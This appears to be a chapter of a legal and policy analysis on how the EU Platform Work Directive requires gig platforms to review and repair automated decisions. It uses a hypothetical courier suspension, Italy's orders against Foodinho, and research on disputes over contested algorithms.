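Colorado lets companies decide whether to repair a tool after reviewers have overruled it. The European Union is stricter with apps through which people find work, such as Uber, Deliveroo and Glovo. If an automated decision infringes the rights of someone working through such a platform, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the "Platform Work Directive", requires the platform to take steps to avoid such decisions in future. Those steps may include changing the system or switching it off. EU governments had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline.

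### One suspended courier

The directive's rules on algorithms protect self-employed people as well as employees. They apply whether software takes a decision or only supports it, so a platform cannot avoid them by having an employee approve the result, as operators have tried to do under Article 22 of the GDPR. They do not cover banks, public agencies or employers that recruit in the ordinary way.

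Suppose a delivery platform uses a trained model to find couriers who keep meals and mark them as delivered. The model gives each courier a score from 0 to 1, and staff consider suspending anyone above 0.90. Nadia often delivers to a hospital whose guards make couriers leave food at a desk 300 metres from the address on the map. Her phone's location never matches the address, her score reaches 0.93, and the platform suspends her on 1 March. The directive then requires the following:

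1. **A human decision.** Article 10 requires a human being to take any decision to suspend an account. If the software had suspended her by itself, the platform would have broken this rule whether or not the suspicion was right.
2. **Reasons.** The platform must give her written reasons by the day the suspension takes effect. It must also name a contact person with whom she can discuss the facts.
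3. **A review.** Nadia, or a representative acting for her, can ask the platform to reconsider. It must send a precise written answer within two weeks of the request.
4. **Rectification.** If the suspension infringed her rights, the platform must put it right within two weeks of having made the decision. If it cannot, it must offer adequate compensation.
5. **Prevention.** "In any event", the platform must take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future. These include, "if appropriate", changing the system or no longer using it.

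The review and rectification deadlines are poorly aligned. If Nadia asks for a review on 6 March, the platform can answer on 20 March and be on time, but it should have lifted the suspension by 15 March. A careful platform would therefore check its suspensions without waiting for complaints.

### What triggers the duty

The last two steps apply only if the decision infringed Nadia's rights, so a mistake alone is not enough. She might argue that the platform broke her contract, which allows suspension only for fraud, or that it held inaccurate data about where she left the meals. A courier whose average rating falls just below a cut-off has a weaker case, because even an arbitrary cut-off may not infringe any right unless it discriminates or breaks a contract or a law.

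The words "such decisions" could also be read narrowly or broadly. The platform might say that it only has to prevent wrongful suspensions at this hospital. Nadia might reply that the same thing will happen at every university, airport and office park where couriers cannot reach the address on the map. The directive does not settle this, and national courts have not had time to.

The phrase "in any event" makes Article 11 stricter than the Digital Services Act, under which a platform can meet its duty on complaints by restoring one post at a time. Under Article 11, a platform that lifts Nadia's suspension and pays her for the two weeks she lost must still address the cause. "If appropriate" qualifies only the change to the system, so the platform may choose another method but must do something.

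Nadia cannot dictate the method. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a duty on an institution from a right that the affected person can invoke, and whether Nadia can insist on some action depends on that distinction. Article 11 phrases prevention as the platform's duty. But Article 19 allows unions and certain other organisations to sue on behalf of one or several workers to enforce "any of the rights or obligations" in the directive. Data protection authorities can also impose fines up to the GDPR's maximum. A union could therefore ask a court to find that the platform had done nothing, and the court could order the platform to disclose confidential evidence, whereas Houston's teachers had no way to obtain what SAS protected as trade secrets.

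Article 11 excludes "business users", a term from an earlier EU regulation for traders who reach consumers through online intermediaries. A platform may argue that some of its self-employed workers are business users. Article 10 would still protect them, because it has no such exclusion.

### What would count as a repair

If the platform had used a written rule, such as "flag every delivery more than 200 metres from the address", a programmer could add an exception for the hospital. With a trained model, the platform has to compare possible repairs on past cases. Suppose it examines the last six months and finds that the model wrongly flagged 12 of the 50 couriers who regularly deliver to the hospital. It then tests four responses, with these invented results:

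| Response | Hospital couriers still wrongly flagged | Other honest couriers newly flagged | Thieves no longer flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt Nadia | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Record the desk as the delivery point | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise the threshold to 0.95 | 5 | 0 | 14 |
| Retrain the model on corrected cases | 2 | 9 | 3 |

Exempting only Nadia would not satisfy the law on any sensible reading, because 11 colleagues would remain exposed to the same mistake. Recording the desk as the delivery point corrects an input without changing any parameters. It would probably be enough for the hospital, though not for the airport. Retraining helps most of the hospital couriers but puts nine others at risk, because changing one part of a trained model can make other parts work less well. If the platform suspended those nine, it would be making new decisions of the kind it has a duty to avoid.

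The engineering objection therefore affects only the choice of repair. A platform can argue that retraining is not "appropriate" because it would harm other couriers, but it then has to find another repair that works. It might tell staff to check the delivery site before they suspend anyone, if it can show that they do so. If no repair works, it has to stop using the model for suspensions.

The directive does not specify how a platform should prove that a repair works. A comparison like the one in the table would be reasonable evidence, and any platform that keeps its past cases could produce it. Without one, a court would have to rely on the platform's own claim that the repair works.

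### Changes that no individual has to request

Article 10 imposes the same duty even if no one has complained. At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect people, and it must involve workers' representatives. If it finds that decisions have infringed someone's rights, it must take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions, including modifying the system if appropriate. It must do the same if it finds a high risk of discrimination at work, even if it has not identified a victim.

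This could help the 11 hospital couriers who never appealed. But the platform conducts the evaluation itself, and two years can pass between evaluations. A platform that retrains its model every week will have used about a hundred versions in that time. The directive partly compensates by requiring that staff who oversee the system have the authority to override it, and by protecting them from dismissal for doing so.

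Under Article 13, platforms must also inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to lead to substantial changes in these systems. The representatives can bring in an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country, but they cannot veto a decision. The duty also covers changes meant to correct a system, so a platform that wanted to retrain its fraud model after Nadia's case might have to consult them first.

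These collective rights depend on employment status. Representatives of self-employed people can receive information and request reviews on their behalf, but Article 15 excludes them from the two-yearly evaluation and the consultation on changes. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a European Commission estimate that about one in five platform workers are wrongly classified as self-employed. The directive makes it easier for those workers to claim employee status, but workers correctly classified as self-employed will still have little collective say over the software.

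### What Italy ordered Foodinho to do

Data protection authorities could order changes to algorithms before the directive existed, and Italy's authority, the Garante, has twice ordered them at Foodinho, which runs the Glovo delivery app in Italy. Foodinho scored its riders with an "excellence system" and gave those with higher scores priority in booking shifts. Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* describes the first order, from June 2021. The Garante accepted that Foodinho needed automated processing to carry out the riders' contracts, but found that the company lacked suitable safeguards, such as a way for riders to contest the results.

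The company had to pay €2.6 million, check regularly that its algorithms gave fair and accurate results, and prevent discriminatory use of customer feedback. It had to repeat the feedback check whenever it changed how feedback counted towards the score. Strictly, this was an order to test the algorithms and build safeguards, and the company could decide what to change if a test went badly, although Reuters' *Italian watchdog takes aim at delivery firm's gig-worker algorithms* (2021) reported it as an order to change the algorithms. According to JD Supra, the authority also fined Deliveroo €2.5 million and required similar checks.

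In October 2022 a Foodinho rider, Sebastian Galassi, died in a road accident during a delivery in Florence, and the company's system then sent his account a deactivation message. Foodinho said that an employee had disabled the account so that nobody else could use it, and that the message went out by mistake. The authority opened a new investigation. Its findings, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), include the weights behind the excellence score in Florence:

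- orders delivered, 45 per cent;
- customer ratings, 33 per cent;
- work at the busiest times, usually dinner on Saturday and Sunday, 17 per cent;
- turning up for booked shifts, 5 per cent.

Each measure ran from 0 to 5 over the rider's last 28 days on the app. Take a rider with 4 for orders, 4 for ratings and 5 for turning up, who never works weekend evenings. Before the system gave extra weight to recent work and rescaled the total, the score would be

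$$0.45 \times 4 + 0.33 \times 4 + 0.17 \times 0 + 0.05 \times 5 = 3.37$$

The score would be 4.22 with full marks for weekend evenings. A parent who cannot work on those evenings would lose 0.85 points even though the arithmetic is correct. An order to check accuracy does not cover a weight like this, because the company chose it deliberately. An order against discrimination might cover it if most of the riders who stay at home on those evenings are women.

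The system also rescaled each measure so that the lowest rider in the city got 0 and the highest got 5. If customer ratings ranged from 4 to 5, a rider with 4.2 would get 1. Correcting one person's figure could therefore change other people's scores, as with Houston's teachers.

In 2022 the company counted 36,545 active riders, deactivated 6,369 accounts and recorded 53,861 account blocks. Many of the blocks concerned routine matters such as an expired document or cash that a rider had not yet paid in. The first message was automatic, and staff lifted the block manually once the rider had fixed the problem.

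In November 2024 the authority found that Foodinho had made no significant change to its handling of riders' data since the 2021 order. It credited only one specific protective measure, the removal in January 2024 of a fixed rating that the system assigned to riders. Foodinho said it had not known about this rating, which is plausible because its Spanish parent company supplied the software. But an operator can hardly repair a system whose logic it does not know. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo*, researchers had also found a second active score that couriers could not see, and the company declined to comment on it.

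The authority fined Foodinho €5 million and repeated much of the earlier order, with tighter instructions. Foodinho had to train the staff who review decisions and ensure they could disregard the algorithm's output. It had 60 days to begin checking its algorithms and another 90 to finish. It also had to obey an Italian law against giving riders fewer chances to work because they refuse jobs, which directly limits what the scoring may reward. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches* reports that the company said it would not contest the measures and would pay a reduced fine. The company also obtained 90 extra days because the work was technically complex.

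In January 2026 Glovo's general manager for Italy told a Milan court that the company had abolished its incentive system, according to LaPresse (2026). He also said that from 19 May 2025 it had deleted riders' past shift data on the instructions of its privacy officer. Four riders wanted the data to support a claim for employee status and back pay from 2019 to 2025. Their lawyers called the explanation implausible because the company had produced such data in a similar case.

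If the manager was right, the scoring ended about four years after the first order, and the evidence of how it had treated people was lost. The same thing could happen under the new directive. It lets courts order a platform to disclose evidence in its control, but such an order does not help if the platform has deleted the evidence. A regulator that orders a change should also order the company to keep the old version and its records until related claims have ended.

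Spain's legislators may have got a faster result. AlgorithmWatch reports that Glovo had supposedly removed the excellence score there to comply with the Rider Law. Refusing orders could previously lower couriers' scores, but they could now do so without a penalty.

### Where the directive is in force

Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had written the directive into national law by late November 2026, according to Human Rights Watch, and eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. 444.hu's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), citing EUobserver, adds Lithuania and reports that four of the 27 member states met the deadline. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had carried out parts of the directive.

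Directives bind governments, and people generally cannot rely on them directly against a private company. A courier in Berlin therefore cannot yet demand an Article 11 review from a platform, although German courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can. The Commission can take governments that implement directives late to the EU court, which fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay in implementing a whistle-blower directive.

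Delay is one of several risks. Human Rights Watch reports that employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the directive. In Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026), Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute warns that the Czech government might use the new law to weaken labour protections in other sectors. The directive forbids governments to use it as grounds for reducing platform workers' protection, but the ban does not cover other workers. In the four countries that met the deadline, platforms may not have to complete their first evaluations until late 2028, so it will be some time before there is evidence on whether the duty changes any software.

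### Contesting as a group

Nadia knows about the hospital desk, but she sees only her own suspension. Her union could ask other couriers and learn that the platform had flagged 12 of the 50 who deliver there. That pattern would show that the fault lay in the system. The union could also continue the case after the platform reinstated Nadia, as the Oversight Board did when Facebook restored the breast cancer post.

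In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance*, Kaminski and Malgieri call for several versions of a group right to contest AI systems. Kaminski had earlier argued, with Urban, for an individual right to contest AI decisions. She and Malgieri observe that recent American and European laws increasingly give affected groups a part in governing AI, and they want the law to treat those groups as rights holders. Article 19 of the directive comes close to a group right, but a union can use it only after an infringement. A fuller right would let couriers challenge the 17 per cent weight for weekend evenings without first proving that it had broken the law in an individual case.

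The best available evidence on how such disputes go is Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*. They searched an incident database, earlier studies and news reports, found 87 candidate disputes and analysed 43 in which identifiable people made specific demands of an organisation. The cases include those in Houston, Arkansas and Idaho and the English exam grades. The organisations responded in six main ways:

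- denying responsibility, for example by blaming a client or the chatbot itself;
- denying or playing down the harm;
- restricting who could bring a challenge, and where;
- defending the algorithm as the better choice;
- keeping the system's workings secret;
- making small concessions or delaying.

Affected individuals acted alone in only two of the 43 cases. One customer won compensation after being misinformed by an Air Canada chatbot, and the airline repaired the fault. The other objected to McDonald's collecting voice data at a drive-through and achieved nothing of substance. Groups sometimes failed too. Google's employees could not stop a cloud contract with the Israeli government because the contract barred the company from withdrawing.

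In the study's coding, 16 of the disputed systems were abandoned and only five were technically repaired. Organisations may well find it easier to drop a system, as Houston and England did, than to fix it. But the ratio exaggerates this tendency, because some cases came from an earlier collection about institutions that had discontinued algorithms. The study also relied on public sources, which favour large, well-publicised disputes over quiet repairs.

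Pi and colleagues describe gains as "often partial or fragile" but do not count how many the organisations later reversed. Arkansas paid people back while resisting an audit, and Amazon continued contested monitoring of its workers while appealing against a fine. Pi and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to treat carrying out a promised change as a separate stage that needs its own pressure. Foodinho's record between 2021 and 2024 supports this advice.

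The directive works better against some of these tactics than others. A platform cannot comply with Article 11 by making an exception for one person, and courts can overcome secrecy. Delay is harder to prevent, because the article sets two-week deadlines for answering and rectifying but none for changing the system. National legislators could add one, since the directive allows them to give workers stronger protection.

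A group right raises a separate problem because members of the group can want opposite things. If 100 riders compete for 60 good shifts, any change to the score that gives one rider a shift takes it from another. Dropping the weight for weekend evenings would help parents and hurt riders who had worked those evenings to move up the ranking. A union may speak mainly for its members, who may be a minority of the riders. Before ordering such a change, a court or regulator should find out who would gain and who would lose, and hear from the riders who would lose. Individual appeals also remain necessary, because the union would not have known about the hospital desk if Nadia had not complained.
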